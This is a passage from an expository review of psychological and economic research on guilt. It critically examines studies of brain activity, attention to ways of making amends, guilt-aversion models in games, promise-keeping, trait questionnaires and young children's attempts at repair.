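After the false feedback, guilt rose and left frontal activity fell. Participants who reported more guilt had lower left frontal activity (r = −0.45). The correlation was −0.25 for anxiety and zero for shame. Guiltier participants were also more interested in the articles about reducing prejudice, while shame was again unrelated. Left frontal activity rose again when participants read the headlines of these articles, and it rose most in those who found them interesting.

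Guilt appeared to make the same people withdraw during the two minutes of sitting still and act when they saw the headlines, so an experimenter who looked at only one of these moments would miss the other effect. This may explain some of the mixed results with guilt appeals, since readers who feel guilty before they see anything they can do may already have begun to turn away.

According to the textbook, all participants received the same feedback, whereas the Association for Psychological Science describes the scores as randomised. Neither account gives results for women who were told they were unprejudiced. Without those results, the drop in left frontal activity could be due to surprise, or to sitting still after an hour of pictures. The correlation with guilt makes these explanations less likely, but people who feel guilty easily may also differ in how their brain activity changes under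 stress.

The second half of the model faces a similar problem. Most things that interest people might increase approach motivation, so left frontal activity could have risen because participants found an article interesting, even if guilt played no part. Participants also had reason to show interest in the articles, because they believed the experimenters had just seen evidence of their prejudice. Reading about prejudice is also not quite reparation, since their supposed brain responses had not harmed anyone.

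A firmer test would randomly assign both the feedback and the opportunity to make amends. Some participants would be told that they were prejudiced and others that they were not, and half of each group would see only headlines about gardening and travel. The dynamic model predicts that guilty participants with no opportunity to make amends would remain withdrawn. That prediction would be wrong if their left frontal activity recovered as much as that of guilty participants who had the opportunity. Even if the prediction held, the result would not show what guilty people want, because all the main accounts could explain why the borrower reaches for her phone.

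### Attention to ways of making amends

A guilty person has to notice a way of making amends before she can use it. In *How guilt leads to reparation?*, Graton and Ric (2017) tested whether guilt helps by drawing people's attention to means of repair, making them quicker to think of these means, or making the means more attractive.

In the experiment on attention, 64 French students wrote for ten minutes about a time they had felt guilty, a time they had felt ashamed, or a typical day. Then a word flashed up on the left or right of a computer screen, followed by a cross on the same side or the opposite side, and they pressed a key to show where the cross was. People whose attention has gone to the word find the cross faster on the same side than on the opposite side, and the difference in time measures how strongly the word attracts attention. Some of the words were about repair, such as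 "apologize" and "compensate". Each set of repair words was matched with a set of control words that were similarly long, common and pleasant.

The table shows the average difference in milliseconds. The last column subtracts the figure for control words from the figure for repair words.

| What participants wrote about | Repair words | Matched control words | Repair minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
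| Feeling guilty | 71.7 | 78.2 | −6.5 |
| Feeling ashamed | 25.7 | 68.9 | −43.2 |
| A typical day | 34.7 | 40.6 | −5.9 |

Repair words drew the attention of guilty participants about twice as strongly as they drew the attention of people who had written about a typical day. Graton and Ric conclude that guilt draws attention to repair, though they note that it also drew attention to the pleasant control words. The last column suggests that this attention to pleasant words may explain the result for repair words. Guilty participants and people who had written about a typical day both paid slightly less attention to repair words than to other pleasant words, and the difference was almost the same in both groups. Only ashamed participants stood out, because they paid unusually little attention to repair words.

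The averages are also imprecise. The standard deviation was about 70 milliseconds among guilty participants and 112 among those who had written about a typical day. With some 21 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of 37 milliseconds between the averages. Graton and Ric found a highly significant difference (*p* < 0.001) after converting each reaction time to its reciprocal, a common way of reducing the influence of very slow responses. Because the result depends so much on how the data are transformed, the experiment needs to be repeated with more people.

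Graton and Ric then tested whether guilt makes people quicker to think of repair. In one experiment, 66 students decided whether strings of letters were real words. In another, 83 students identified words that slowly became visible on a screen. Guilt did not make students recognise repair words faster in either experiment. This is a little surprising, because thirsty people recognise words about drinking faster, and a desire to make amends might be expected to work the same way. The null results ease the worry that, in the attention experiment, writing about a guilty episode had kept repair words in students' minds because they had probably used words such as "apologise". If it had, students should also have recognised those words faster. In a final experiment, guilt made people's attitudes to repair words more positive.

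None of these experiments gave participants anything to repair, so they tested the link between guilt and attention but not whether attention affects amends. Graton and Mailliez acknowledged in 2019 that little was known about the processes linking guilt to helping. They also argued that the usual explanations are incomplete. A desire to feel better does not explain why a guilty person would help someone rather than watch television, and knowing that she has broken a norm does not tell her how to put things right. They think attention could explain how guilt leads to repair, by directing her to whatever means are available.

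Graton and Mailliez use this idea to explain two results that seem to conflict. Guilty participants in De Hooge's experiments gave more to the victim and less to other people, while those in one of Ketelaar and Au's games cooperated with people they had not harmed. Graton and Mailliez attribute the first result to attention being fixed on the victim, and the second to attention to opportunities for repair in general. But if guilt can direct attention either to the victim or to any opportunity to do good, the account will fit whatever guilty people do. It needs to specify in advance which of these they will notice. Researchers could then test it by tracking participants' eye movements or changing what they notice. For example, an experimenter might place a repair shop's card in front of some borrowers and half hide it behind a menu for others. If guilt makes people search for means of repair,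 it should make the most difference when the card is hard to see.

More recent work on attention has not tested this. Zhao, Yang and Hu (2023), in *Guilt-inducing interaction with others modulates subsequent attentional orienting via their gaze*, made participants feel guilty towards a person and then showed them that person's face looking to one side. People normally find a target faster if it appears where a face is looking. When the target appeared 200 milliseconds after the face, guilt made no difference. After 700 milliseconds, participants followed the gaze of the person they felt guilty towards less than other people's. They may have been avoiding that person or struggling to look away from the face. Only the second explanation fits the idea that guilt fixes attention on the victim. The task also gave participants no way to make amends.

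### Brain imaging and the step to compensation

The most detailed recent study of the whole sequence is the shock experiment by Zhu and colleagues. They predicted that harm would affect guilt more than shame and that responsibility would affect shame more than guilt, because they think guilt serves to limit harm to people one values, while shame serves to protect one's reputation.

Participants reported similar average levels of guilt and shame, so the closer link between guilt and compensation is not simply due to people having felt more guilt than shame. Zhu and colleagues did not ask about emotions during the game because the questions might have drawn attention to those emotions and changed the payments. They also did not measure indebtedness, and participants who paid because they felt indebted may have remembered that feeling as guilt.

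Their model of the payments divides the harm by the number of people who made a mistake. They compared it with models in which people multiply harm by their degree of responsibility, running from 4 when the participant alone was wrong to 1 when all four players were. With the strongest shock, level 4, the two rules give these values:

| Number of people at fault | Harm divided by number at fault | Harm multiplied by responsibility |
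|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

When a second person is also at fault, division cuts the value by half and multiplication cuts it by a quarter. The payments fitted division better. They also fitted a model in which participants ignored their own interests. But participants could lose at most 5 yuan in a round, and only five of the 112 rounds counted for real money, so we can infer little from this about someone who has to pay £200 for a lens.

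Zhu and colleagues scanned their 42 participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. As each participant's share of the harm grew, activity fell in the striatum, which helps compute value, and in the posterior insula, which other studies have linked to unfairness. No region responded significantly to harm multiplied by responsibility. Zhu and colleagues take this as further support for division, but the support is modest because fMRI can easily miss a weak response.

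Zhu and colleagues learned less about guilt itself from the brain scans. Participants differed in how steeply their guilt rose with harm or responsibility, but no region's activity was significantly related to these differences. People who paid more when they felt guiltier had more activity in the left temporal pole, which helps people understand others. To check for bias in comparing regions, the researchers repeated the analysis, leaving out a different participant each time. In 27 of the 42 repetitions, the temporal pole no longer passed the threshold for significance. The same kind of check weakened the evidence that part of the left prefrontal cortex is more involved in paying out of shame than out of guilt. The researchers told their reviewers that two significant comparisons between regions had become only marginally significant, and that one had gone from *p* = 0.012 to *p* = 0.053.

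They also report a mediation analysis for the anterior middle cingulate cortex, a region that many studies of guilt find active. Participants who said in a questionnaire that they tended to make amends showed a stronger response there to their share of the harm, and they paid more. The estimated indirect effect through this response was 0.10 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.21). The analysis relates a general inclination to make amends to actual payments and does not include felt guilt. As with any mediation analysis of this kind, something else may have raised both the brain response and the payments.

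Researchers often go further and infer an emotion from the region that is active. This is risky because most regions do many things. According to the review of earlier research in *Two Sides of the Same Coin in Female Borderline Personality Disorder*, both guilt and shame involve the anterior insula, a region near the side of the brain. Zhu and colleagues add sadness, disgust and indebtedness to the list. Suppose the anterior insula is active in 80 per cent of people who feel guilty and 40 per cent of people who do not, and that half the people in a study feel guilty. The probability that someone with an active insula feels guilty is then

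(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

which is only somewhat better than the 0.5 we started with. (The percentages are invented.)

Better experimental design can reduce this problem. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, either the participant or a partner chose between a safe and a risky sum of money for both of them. Every few rounds, participants reported how happy they were. They became less happy when the partner did badly, and the drop was larger if they had made the choice themselves. The researchers treated this extra drop as guilt and found that it went with more activity in the left anterior insula. Because the partner lost out in both cases, pity alone cannot easily explain the difference. Regret at having made a bad bet might explain it, though, since regret and guilt would both lower happiness.

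Even if a brain region did track guilt, its activity might play no part in producing compensation. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, areas that control movement became more active as more people shared the blame. The researchers think participants may have been preparing to press the button that set the payment. Such activity can predict a decision very well without explaining why the person made it.

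Studies of brain damage come closer to showing what a region contributes. *Negative Self-Conscious Emotions* describes work by Beer, Keltner and colleagues with patients who had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. In a game with a stranger, the patients teased more inappropriately than healthy participants and were less likely to apologise or otherwise try to put things right. Yet they reported just as much embarrassment afterwards. This suggests that a person can feel a self-critical emotion without making the usual attempt at repair. But the emotion was embarrassment rather than guilt, and the patients may not have realised they had done anything that needed repairing.

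Researchers can also temporarily disrupt a brain region in healthy people. In *Prefrontal-dependent and gender-specific modulation of guilt emotion on human early visual perception*, participants felt guilty towards a partner and then judged the size of a circle that contained the partner's face and was surrounded by other circles. Guilt strengthened the illusion created by the surrounding circles, but only among women with female partners, and disrupting part of the left prefrontal cortex reversed this effect. Researchers could use the same method to test whether a region matters for compensation, by disrupting it after participants had learned what they had done and then measuring both their guilt and their payments. If payments fell while guilt stayed the same, the region would probably matter for what people do about guilt. If both fell, the disruption might have reduced payments by reducing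 guilt or by making the harm seem less serious.

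## Anticipated guilt and the choice not to do wrong

Most of the experiments described so far began after somebody had done harm. But guilt may have much of its influence earlier, when a person thinks about doing something wrong, expects to feel guilty and decides against it. This is hard to observe, because the person does no harm and often feels nothing that anyone could measure. Psychologists have studied it through a general theory of how emotions affect behaviour, and economists through games in which one player can disappoint another.

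### Learning from guilt

Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007) argue in *How Emotion Shapes Behavior* that conscious emotions work mainly as feedback on what a person has already done. Many people assume instead that emotions cause behaviour directly, as when fear makes someone run. The paper uses guilt as an example. A woman upsets a friend and feels guilty. Her guilt makes her go over what she did and think about what she could have done instead. She remembers her conclusion as an if-then rule, and a trace of bad feeling stays attached to her old way of acting. When she is next tempted to act that way, the trace returns as a brief twinge and she chooses something else.

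The theory distinguishes full emotions from what it calls automatic affect. A full emotion builds up slowly and usually involves bodily arousal and a lot of thought. Automatic affect is a quick sense that something is good or bad, and can arise in a fraction of a second. The borrower, about to put a friend's laptop on a wobbly café table, may therefore decide not to without feeling full guilt or remembering the camera. The study that sampled people's feelings during the day found that mild guilt is common, but Baumeister and colleagues estimate that people feel strong guilt for only a few minutes a week. This fits a system in which people occasionally learn from strong guilt and are often reminded by milder feelings, though strong guilt would also be rare if people seldom did anything very bad.

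In 1964 Schachter and Latané gave students a chance to cheat on a test that supposedly affected their course grade. Students who had unknowingly taken a tranquilliser that blocks bodily arousal cheated more than the others. Baumeister and colleagues conclude that the prospect of guilt normally holds students back. The experiment is useful because it altered emotion before the wrongdoing, but the drug probably also reduced students' fear of getting caught. The result also fits poorly with Baumeister and colleagues' suggestion that the twinges of emotion that guide behaviour need no bodily arousal, since a drug that blocks arousal should then have little effect on them.

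When people wrote about times they had wronged someone, those who had felt guilty were more likely than those who had not to mention learning a lesson and changing their behaviour. In a group game run by Fehr and Gächter, players could punish free-riders, who took advantage of the others' contributions. Free-riders stopped after being punished, even when they moved to a new group with none of the people who had punished them. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that other people's anger made the free-riders feel guilty, but they may simply have learned that free-riding can be expensive.

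Studies of patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex show more directly that emotional responses help people learn. In a card game where some decks offered large rewards but occasional very large losses, the patients went back to a risky deck sooner after a large loss than healthy players did. But the game only tested whether players learned to protect their own money, and someone could learn that without learning to avoid hurting a friend.

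Baumeister and colleagues go further and argue that even people who act on a present emotion often do so because of one they anticipate. They rely on an experiment by Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini (1984), who gave some participants a harmless pill and told them it would fix their mood for about an hour. Among participants not told this, sad people helped more than people in a neutral mood, but among those who thought their mood was fixed, sad people helped the least. Sad people therefore seem to help because they expect helping to cheer them up. Bushman and colleagues later found that the same procedure removed the effect of anger on aggression.

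The experiments with this pill that Baumeister and colleagues describe concerned sadness, distress and anger. Repeating them with guilt would be a good test of the relief account. If guilty people thought that nothing could ease their guilt for an hour and still paid for the damage, they would need a reason other than relief. The experimenters would have to delay any other chance to pay, because a borrower who expects her guilt to return after an hour may pay now to prevent that.

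The argument also changes what counts as anticipation. A borrower who repays a debt to feel better already feels guilty, but she is acting on the relief she expects. On this theory, her payment is evidence that anticipated emotion influences behaviour, whereas most psychologists would call it an effect of felt guilt.

*On emotion specificity in decision making* defends the opposing view, describing emotions as motivational processes with stable and quite predictable effects on behaviour. Baumeister and colleagues object that people have far more kinds of behaviour than kinds of emotion, so an emotion alone cannot determine what someone does. Guilt seems to support this objection, since guilty people may compensate the victim, punish themselves or withdraw. But defenders of the opposing view can reply that guilt reliably produces a motive, and that circumstances determine which action will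 serve it. The dispute is then about whether this motive comes from the feeling itself or from what people expect to feel later.

### Counting the tests

If anticipated emotion affects behaviour and judgement more than felt emotion does, tests of its effects should be statistically significant more often. *How Often Does Currently Felt Emotion Predict Social Behavior and Judgment?* (DeWall and colleagues, 2016) counted the results of tests of both. Only 22 per cent of the tests of felt emotion were significant, compared with 87 per cent of the much rarer tests of anticipated emotion.

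*Does Emotion Cause Behavior (Apart from Making People Do Stupid, Destructive Things)?* (Baumeister, DeWall and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2008 count covering more than 4,000 articles in one leading journal. The articles contained nearly 400 tests of whether an emotion mediated a situation's effect. For example, Twenge and colleagues had tested whether rejected people become aggressive because they feel distressed. Only 17 per cent of the tests on behaviour and 18 per cent of those on judgement were significant, when chance alone would produce about 5 per cent.

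The comparison between these percentages is unfair. Researchers who think rejection makes people aggressive for some reason other than distress often measure distress to rule it out, so they hope for a null result and can publish it. Hardly anyone measures anticipated guilt unless they expect it to matter, so a null result would be disappointing and harder to publish. Baumeister and colleagues themselves observe that authors, reviewers or editors seem to have treated emotion as an explanation to rule out.

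The percentage of significant results also depends on how sensitive the studies were. Suppose a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If a proportion *r* of the effects are real, the expected proportion of significant results is

0.8*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*)

Setting this equal to 0.22 gives an *r* of about 0.23. If the studies had only a 40 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, *r* would be about 0.49. The same count is therefore compatible with felt emotion mattering in about a quarter of cases or about half. The figure of 87 per cent for anticipated emotion is suspiciously high. Even if every effect were real, studies with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it would succeed only about 80 per cent of the time, so researchers may have left some failures unpublished.

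The way researchers measure anticipated guilt may also make it look more important than it is. Someone who says she would feel terrible about cheating has reason to add that she would not cheat, if only to sound consistent. Studies that compare predicted guilt with stated intentions will therefore tend to find a link, whether or not predicted guilt affects what people do.

*The Impact of Incidental Emotion on Prosocial Behavior* (2025) notes that studies of how unrelated emotions affect helping have had inconsistent results, which is an independent reason to doubt that felt emotions have simple effects. But the counts by DeWall and colleagues cover emotions in general, so guilt could still be one of the more effective emotions despite the low average. The counts give some support to the view that researchers have neglected anticipated emotion, but little reason to believe that anticipated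 guilt is four times as influential as felt guilt.

### The mathematics of guilt aversion

Economists have made anticipated guilt precise enough to calculate with. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Guilt in Games*, define it in terms of expectations. One player lets another down if, because of what he does, the other gets less money than she expected before the game began. Guilt aversion is a preference for not letting others down in this way. When one person divides money with another, the simple version is

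*U* = *m* − *θ* × max(0, *e* − *g*)

where *U* is the value of the outcome to the giver, *m* is the money he keeps, *e* is what he thinks the recipient expects, and *g* is what he gives. The number *θ* measures how sensitive he is to guilt. The expression max(0, *e* − *g*) is the shortfall, which is zero if he gives at least what the recipient expects.

Suppose the giver has 10, thinks the recipient expects 4, and is deciding whether to give 1 or 4. If he gives 1, he keeps 9 but falls short by 3, which produces guilt of 3*θ*, so the outcome is worth 9 − 3*θ* to him. If he gives 4, he keeps 6 and has no shortfall, so the outcome is worth 6. He therefore gives 4 only if *θ* is greater than 1.

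If the giver can choose any amount, he gives exactly 4 when *θ* is above 1 and nothing when *θ* is below 1. In the first case, each unit up to 4 reduces his guilt by more than he loses by giving it, and further units don't reduce it at all. Real people often give something in between, which the formula could produce only if guilt rose more steeply as the shortfall grew. The formula also implies that a guilt-averse giver would give all 10 to a recipient who expected all 10.

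When another player's disappointment could have several causes, Battigalli and Dufwenberg count only the part that the player could have prevented. They also distinguish "simple guilt" from "guilt from blame", in which a player cares how much others think he was willing to let them down. They illustrate the difference with a game in which Ann and Bob can each steal from Cleo, who has $2. A lone thief gets $2, and two thieves get $1 each. Cleo sees only that her money is gone.

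Suppose Cleo expects neither Ann nor Bob to steal, and Ann has a *θ* of 1.5. With simple guilt, Ann would gain $2 by stealing, but her guilt would be 1.5 × 2 = 3, so she leaves the money alone. With guilt from blame, her guilt also depends on how likely Cleo thinks it is that she stole. If Cleo suspects Ann and Bob equally, Ann's guilt is 1.5 × 2 × ½ = 1.5, so she steals. An experimenter who hides who did what can therefore test whether people care about disappointing others or about being blamed.

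Guilt aversion also differs from wanting the best for other people. In another of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's examples, Ann can give Bob either a safe $5 or a gamble with equal chances of $0 and $12, and her own payoff is the same either way. If Bob expects her to choose the gamble, he expects $6 on average. The gamble would then leave him $6 short half the time, an average shortfall of $3, while the safe option would leave him $1 short. A guilt-averse Ann therefore chooses the safe $5, whereas someone who simply wanted Bob to have as much money as possible would choose the gamble.

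### Why people keep promises

Guilt aversion could explain why promises work even when nobody can enforce them. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Charness and Dufwenberg had one player, A, choose between taking $5 each for himself and his partner, B, and leaving the decision to B. B could then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gave A $12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise. The share of Bs who chose to roll was 44 per cent when they could not send a message and 67 per cent when they could send one beforehand. Many of the messages were promises.

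The explanation is that a promise raises what A expects, which makes it more unpleasant for B to let him down. If A trusts B and thinks there is a probability *p* that she will roll, he expects $10*p* on average. By refusing to roll, B gains $4. Once in six times the die would have left A with nothing anyway, so her refusal adds an average of 10*p* × 5/6 to the shortfall. B should therefore roll if

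*θ* > 4 / (10*p* × 5/6) = 0.48/*p*

If A thinks she is 60 per cent likely to roll, she will do so only if *θ* exceeds 0.8. If a promise raises A's estimate to 90 per cent, *θ* need only exceed 0.53. The promise therefore leads some people to roll who would otherwise take the $14, which helps to justify A's confidence.

Charness and Dufwenberg asked the Bs what they thought the As expected, and those who rolled tended to think the As expected more. Fear of blame is a less likely explanation, because an A who gets nothing cannot tell whether B refused to roll the die or had bad luck. But Bs who were going to roll anyway may have assumed that everyone expected them to.

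Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested a simpler explanation, that people like to keep their word. After the players had exchanged messages, he gave some of them a different partner without telling the recipients. The player who had to decide could find out whether the new partner had received a promise from somebody else. A recipient promised cooperation by somebody else expects as much as one whose current partner made the promise, so a guilt-averse player should treat the two alike. But players were no more cooperative towards new partners who had received a promise than towards those who had not. Vanberg concluded that changes in expectations cannot account for the effect of promises, and that people have a preference for keeping promises as such.

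The experiment is good evidence that guilt aversion alone doesn't explain promise-keeping, but it leaves open that people keep promises because they expect to feel guilty if they break them, which is anticipated guilt in the ordinary sense. Most philosophers would find this a more natural case of guilt than the economists' version, since breaking a promise is wrong, while disappointing a hopeful stranger often isn't. For example, a man who always turns up late might promise to be on time, knowing that his friend doesn't believe him. According to the formula, he should expect to feel little guilt if he is late again. If he expects to feel guilty anyway, the formula leaves out part of his guilt.

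Neither experiment randomly assigned who made a promise, so the players who chose to promise may have been more cooperative from the start. Vanberg's random change of partners partly solves this problem, because it let him compare people who had all made promises and differed only in whether they still had the same partner.

### Telling people what others expect

A more direct way to test guilt aversion is to tell players what their partners expect. In *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues asked recipients how much they expected to get and passed the answer on to the person deciding how much to give. If people dislike falling short of expectations, those who learned of a higher expectation should have given more, but the amount they gave was almost unrelated to what the recipient expected.

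Ellingsen and colleagues think earlier studies had cause and effect backwards. A person who intends to be generous tends to assume that other people are like her and expect generosity, so her intention produces her belief about their expectations. Suppose half the players will give 5 whatever anyone expects, and believe that recipients expect 5, while the other half will give 1 and believe that recipients expect 1. Beliefs and gifts would match perfectly even though nobody minded letting anyone down. Telling players what their recipients expect prevents this, because the players' beliefs then come from the recipients.

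However, a stranger's guess may carry little moral weight. If a recipient expects 8 out of 10, the giver may think she is greedy and give her less. Opposite reactions can also cancel out in the average. In *Surprising Gifts* (2015), Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner argued that some people enjoy giving more than the recipient expects. Because a high expectation is harder to exceed, it may lead these people to give less. In their experiments, higher expectations led some people to give more and others to give less. If half the givers add 50 cents for each extra dollar the recipient expects and the other half subtract 50 cents, the average effect is zero even though everyone has responded.

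Together these experiments make it unlikely that most people simply aim to meet whatever expectations others have. They are consistent with the weaker claim that some people try to meet expectations they regard as legitimate. The formula could allow for this if *e* stood for what the recipient is entitled to expect. But somebody would then have to decide what she is entitled to, which is the moral question the economists had hoped to avoid.

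### Guilt or sensitivity to expectations

Battigalli and Dufwenberg's model requires only that a player choose as if he were trying to avoid a likely shortfall from what the other person expected. They do not say that he experiences the utility in their formula, and he may never find out what the other person expected or how the game ended. The model describes a choice before the act and does not include the feeling of guilt, a wish to make amends or a point at which guilt ends.

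This makes it uncertain whether the model is about guilt at all. A giver may meet expectations because he wants to be liked, fears an angry reply, or takes what others expect as a clue to what people normally give, and the formula fits all of these motives. It also gives odd results in familiar cases. If the borrower's friend expected the camera to come back ruined, a cracked lens does not disappoint her, and the formula implies that the borrower has nothing to feel guilty about. Most people would feel guilty anyway, and perhaps guiltier towards a friend who had lent the camera despite her doubts.

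In *Triangulating the Neural, Psychological, and Economic Bases of Guilt Aversion* (2011), Chang and colleagues tried to connect the guilt-aversion model with the feeling of guilt. Participants in a brain scanner decided how much money to return to partners who had invested in them, and also reported how much they thought each partner expected. They tended to return about that amount. When asked afterwards about returning other amounts, they said they would have felt guiltier if they had returned less.

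Guilt aversion predicts these answers, but participants gave them after making their choices and may have been justifying their generosity. The anterior insula and several other regions were more active when participants met expectations, while regions linked to reward, including the nucleus accumbens, were more active when they returned less. Chang and colleagues take the insula's response as a sign of anticipated guilt, but the insula is also active in many other emotions, so its response could equally reflect fear of the partner's anger or the discomfort of giving up money.

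A person may also help because she looks forward to the pleasure of helping, which economists call warm glow. Erlandsson, Jungstrand and Västfjäll (2016) separated this from anticipated guilt. They described situations in which participants could help someone, and varied how personally responsible the participants were for helping. Participants expected to feel guiltier about not helping when they had more responsibility. Responsibility did not increase the pleasure they expected from helping, and when the same people rated both emotions, they expected slightly more pleasure when they had less responsibility.

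This is good evidence that anticipated guilt is more than the absence of an expected pleasure, because the same change in the situation affected the two differently. A game might also distinguish them. In the earlier example, a giver with a *θ* of 2 gives 4 and stops, because he has met the recipient's expectations. A giver who feels no guilt but gets pleasure worth 2 from each unit he gives would give all 10. However, the people in Erlandsson and colleagues' study were imagining their feelings, so the results are better evidence of what people expect to feel than of what makes them help.

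### Whether people predict their guilt accurately

Anticipated guilt can deter people even if they are wrong about how they will feel. Baumeister and colleagues review research showing that people usually overestimate their future emotions, especially how long they will last. University students expected to be much happier in a popular hall of residence than in an unpopular one, but a year later the two groups were equally happy. Lecturers expected to be miserable for a long time if they were refused a permanent post, but those who were refused recovered fairly quickly. Ent and Baumeister's unpublished study suggests that people also overestimate their future guilt, at least about missing their own goals.

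Baumeister and colleagues argue that overestimating future emotions is useful. A person who expects severe and lasting guilt will avoid doing wrong, and because actual guilt fades quickly, it will not disturb her later decisions. If people generally underestimated their emotions, they would often do things they later regretted. This shows how overestimation could help, but not that it exists for that reason. The theory also has to explain why people who learn so much from their emotions do not learn how quickly those emotions fade.

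Part of the answer may be that people who are deterred from doing something don't find out whether they forecast their feelings correctly. Suppose the borrower can either hide the crack or own up and pay £200 for the lens. If she expects guilt that she would pay £300 to avoid, she will own up, and never discover that she would have felt only £100 worth. If she expects £100 worth but would really feel £300 worth, she will hide the crack and discover her mistake. People therefore have more chances to correct forecasts that are too low than forecasts that are too high. This cannot be the whole explanation, because lecturers who are refused a post do find out how they feel.

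Researchers who want to measure how accurately people anticipate guilt face the same obstacle. They could ask 100 people how guilty they would feel about keeping a lost wallet, then arrange for each to find one. If the 60 who expected the most guilt handed the wallet in, the researchers could compare predicted and actual guilt only for the other 40, whom the prospect of guilt had not deterred. Making everyone keep the wallet would not help, because people who have no choice have less reason to feel guilty.

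## Guilt and conduct over months and years

A borrower who pays for a cracked lens may be just as careless with the next camera. Most of the experiments described so far could not have detected this, because they ended within an hour or so. Ketelaar and Au waited an unusually long time, a week, before their second game.

To study longer periods, researchers have mostly measured how prone people are to guilt, then recorded who helps, who misbehaves and who returns to jail. Some of these studies cover many years, but they compare guilt-prone people with others, and any difference need not be due to guilt about a particular act.

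### Scenarios and checklists

In the Test of Self-Conscious Affect, a scenario questionnaire, people read about everyday misdeeds and rate how likely they would be to react in various ways. An item about a cracked lens might offer the reactions "I would keep thinking that I should have been more careful" and "I would offer to pay". *Assessing Jail Inmates' Proneness to Shame and Guilt* (Tangney, Stuewig and colleagues, 2011) examined an offender version of the test in a sample of 550 jail inmates held on felony charges.

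On a checklist, people rate how often they have feelings such as guilt or remorse, without responding to scenarios. The two methods can therefore rank the same people differently. A woman who seldom does anything wrong, but always makes amends when she does, may score high on scenarios and low on a checklist. A depressed man who wakes up feeling guilty about nothing in particular may score the opposite way.

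Tignor and Colvin (2017), in *The Interpersonal Adaptiveness of Dispositional Guilt and Shame*, pooled 63 results and found an average correlation of 0.13 between guilt-proneness and prosocial orientation, a general tendency to help and care about others. If both are normally distributed, about 54 per cent of people with above-average guilt scores would also be above average in prosocial orientation, compared with 46 per cent of everyone else. But the correlation was significantly stronger when guilt-proneness was measured with scenario questionnaires than with checklists, so the average is a poor guide to the result for either type of measure.

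The result also depends on what researchers do about shame, which had a slight negative correlation with prosocial orientation (−0.05). People who score high on guilt tend to score high on shame too. Many researchers therefore remove from the guilt scores whatever they share with the shame scores, and report what is called a semi-partial correlation. If guilt and shame scores correlate at 0.5 (an invented figure), the correlation for guilt becomes

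(0.13 + 0.05 × 0.5) / √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.18

Tignor and Colvin found that semi-partial correlations, which separate guilt from shame, were stronger. These correlations may interest theorists, but they don't reflect what most guilty people feel, because guilt usually comes with shame.

Tignor also gave both kinds of questionnaire to the same people. According to an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, high checklist scores correlated with depression, low self-esteem and more unpleasant feelings in daily life. High scenario scores correlated with agreeableness, concern for others and more frequent everyday acts like volunteering or looking after a friend. Tignor concluded that researchers who argue about whether guilt is good or bad for people have been measuring two different things.

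Checklist results may be weaker partly because checklists pick up guilt that has little to do with wrongdoing. *Toward an Integrated Clinical-Developmental Model of Guilt* (Malti, 2016) distinguishes moral guilt, which usually leads people to repair real damage, from neurotic guilt, which is out of proportion or baseless. For example, some victims of abuse feel guilty because they believe they provoked their abuser. They have nothing to repair, but a checklist counts their guilt the same way as a thief's. So the weaker results do not show that guilt about real wrongdoing fails to make people helpful.

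### The problem of circular questions

The better results with scenarios may be partly circular, because many of the items ask about making amends. For example, suppose half the items concern feeling bad and half concern repair, and the two halves are equally variable and uncorrelated. Suppose also that helpfulness correlates at 0.4 with the repair half and not at all with the feeling half. The total score will then correlate with helpfulness at 0.4/√2, or about 0.28. A researcher who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that guilty feelings make people helpful.

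Switching to another questionnaire may not help. *Shame Proneness and Guilt Proneness* reports that people completed five questionnaires based on quite different theories, and that the guilt scales all seemed to measure much the same thing. It also describes a follow-up in which the typical guilt-prone response included approach behaviour, such as making amends, as well as judging one's act to be bad.

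The Guilt and Shame Proneness scale (GASP) makes the problem easier to investigate. *Introducing the GASP Scale* describes separate guilt subscales for criticising one's own behaviour and for wanting to repair the harm. A researcher can leave out the repair items and see whether the self-criticism items still predict conduct. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, self-criticism scores predicted compensation at least as well as repair scores did, so the repair items are unlikely to explain the whole relationship. But a wish to appear decent may lead people both to say they would feel terrible about a misdeed and to pay compensation.

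Defenders of scenario questionnaires can reply that a wish to repair is part of guilt, so a good measure has to include it. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the questionnaires poorly suited to testing whether the feeling produces the wish. This problem is less serious when the outcome is something other than repair, such as an arrest the following year.

### What children do with a broken toy

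Young children cannot fill in questionnaires, so psychologists watch what they do after a mishap. In the 1990s, researchers gave children aged two to four an experimenter's treasured teddy bear, rigged so that its arm fell off. Some children tried to mend it or owned up, while others looked away and avoided the experimenter. *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* (Nikolić and Hepach, 2026) reports that researchers have since seen similar reactions at 18 months.

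Toddlers who tried to repair the toy or confessed later helped the same experimenter more quickly with something unrelated. A study of children aged two to five found a similar pattern. But guilt has no distinctive facial expression, so these researchers inferred it largely from attempts at repair. Scenario questionnaires have the same problem. A helpful child will mend the toy and also pick up a dropped pencil, whether or not she feels guilty. She may also feel sorry for the experimenter, or have parents who insist that she clear up after herself.

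To separate guilt from sympathy, Vaish and colleagues varied who caused the harm. Children aged two and three either seemed to knock down someone's block tower by accident or saw an adult do it. In two other conditions, the child's or the adult's actions harmed nobody. Three-year-olds did more to repair the tower when they had knocked it down themselves than when the adult had. Two-year-olds did not, so their apparent guilt may be ordinary sympathy.

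This is much better evidence than a correlation, because temperament and upbringing should average out between the groups. Still, a three-year-old may fix what she broke without feeling guilty, either because she has learned the rule that whoever breaks something has to fix it, or because she expects a scolding.

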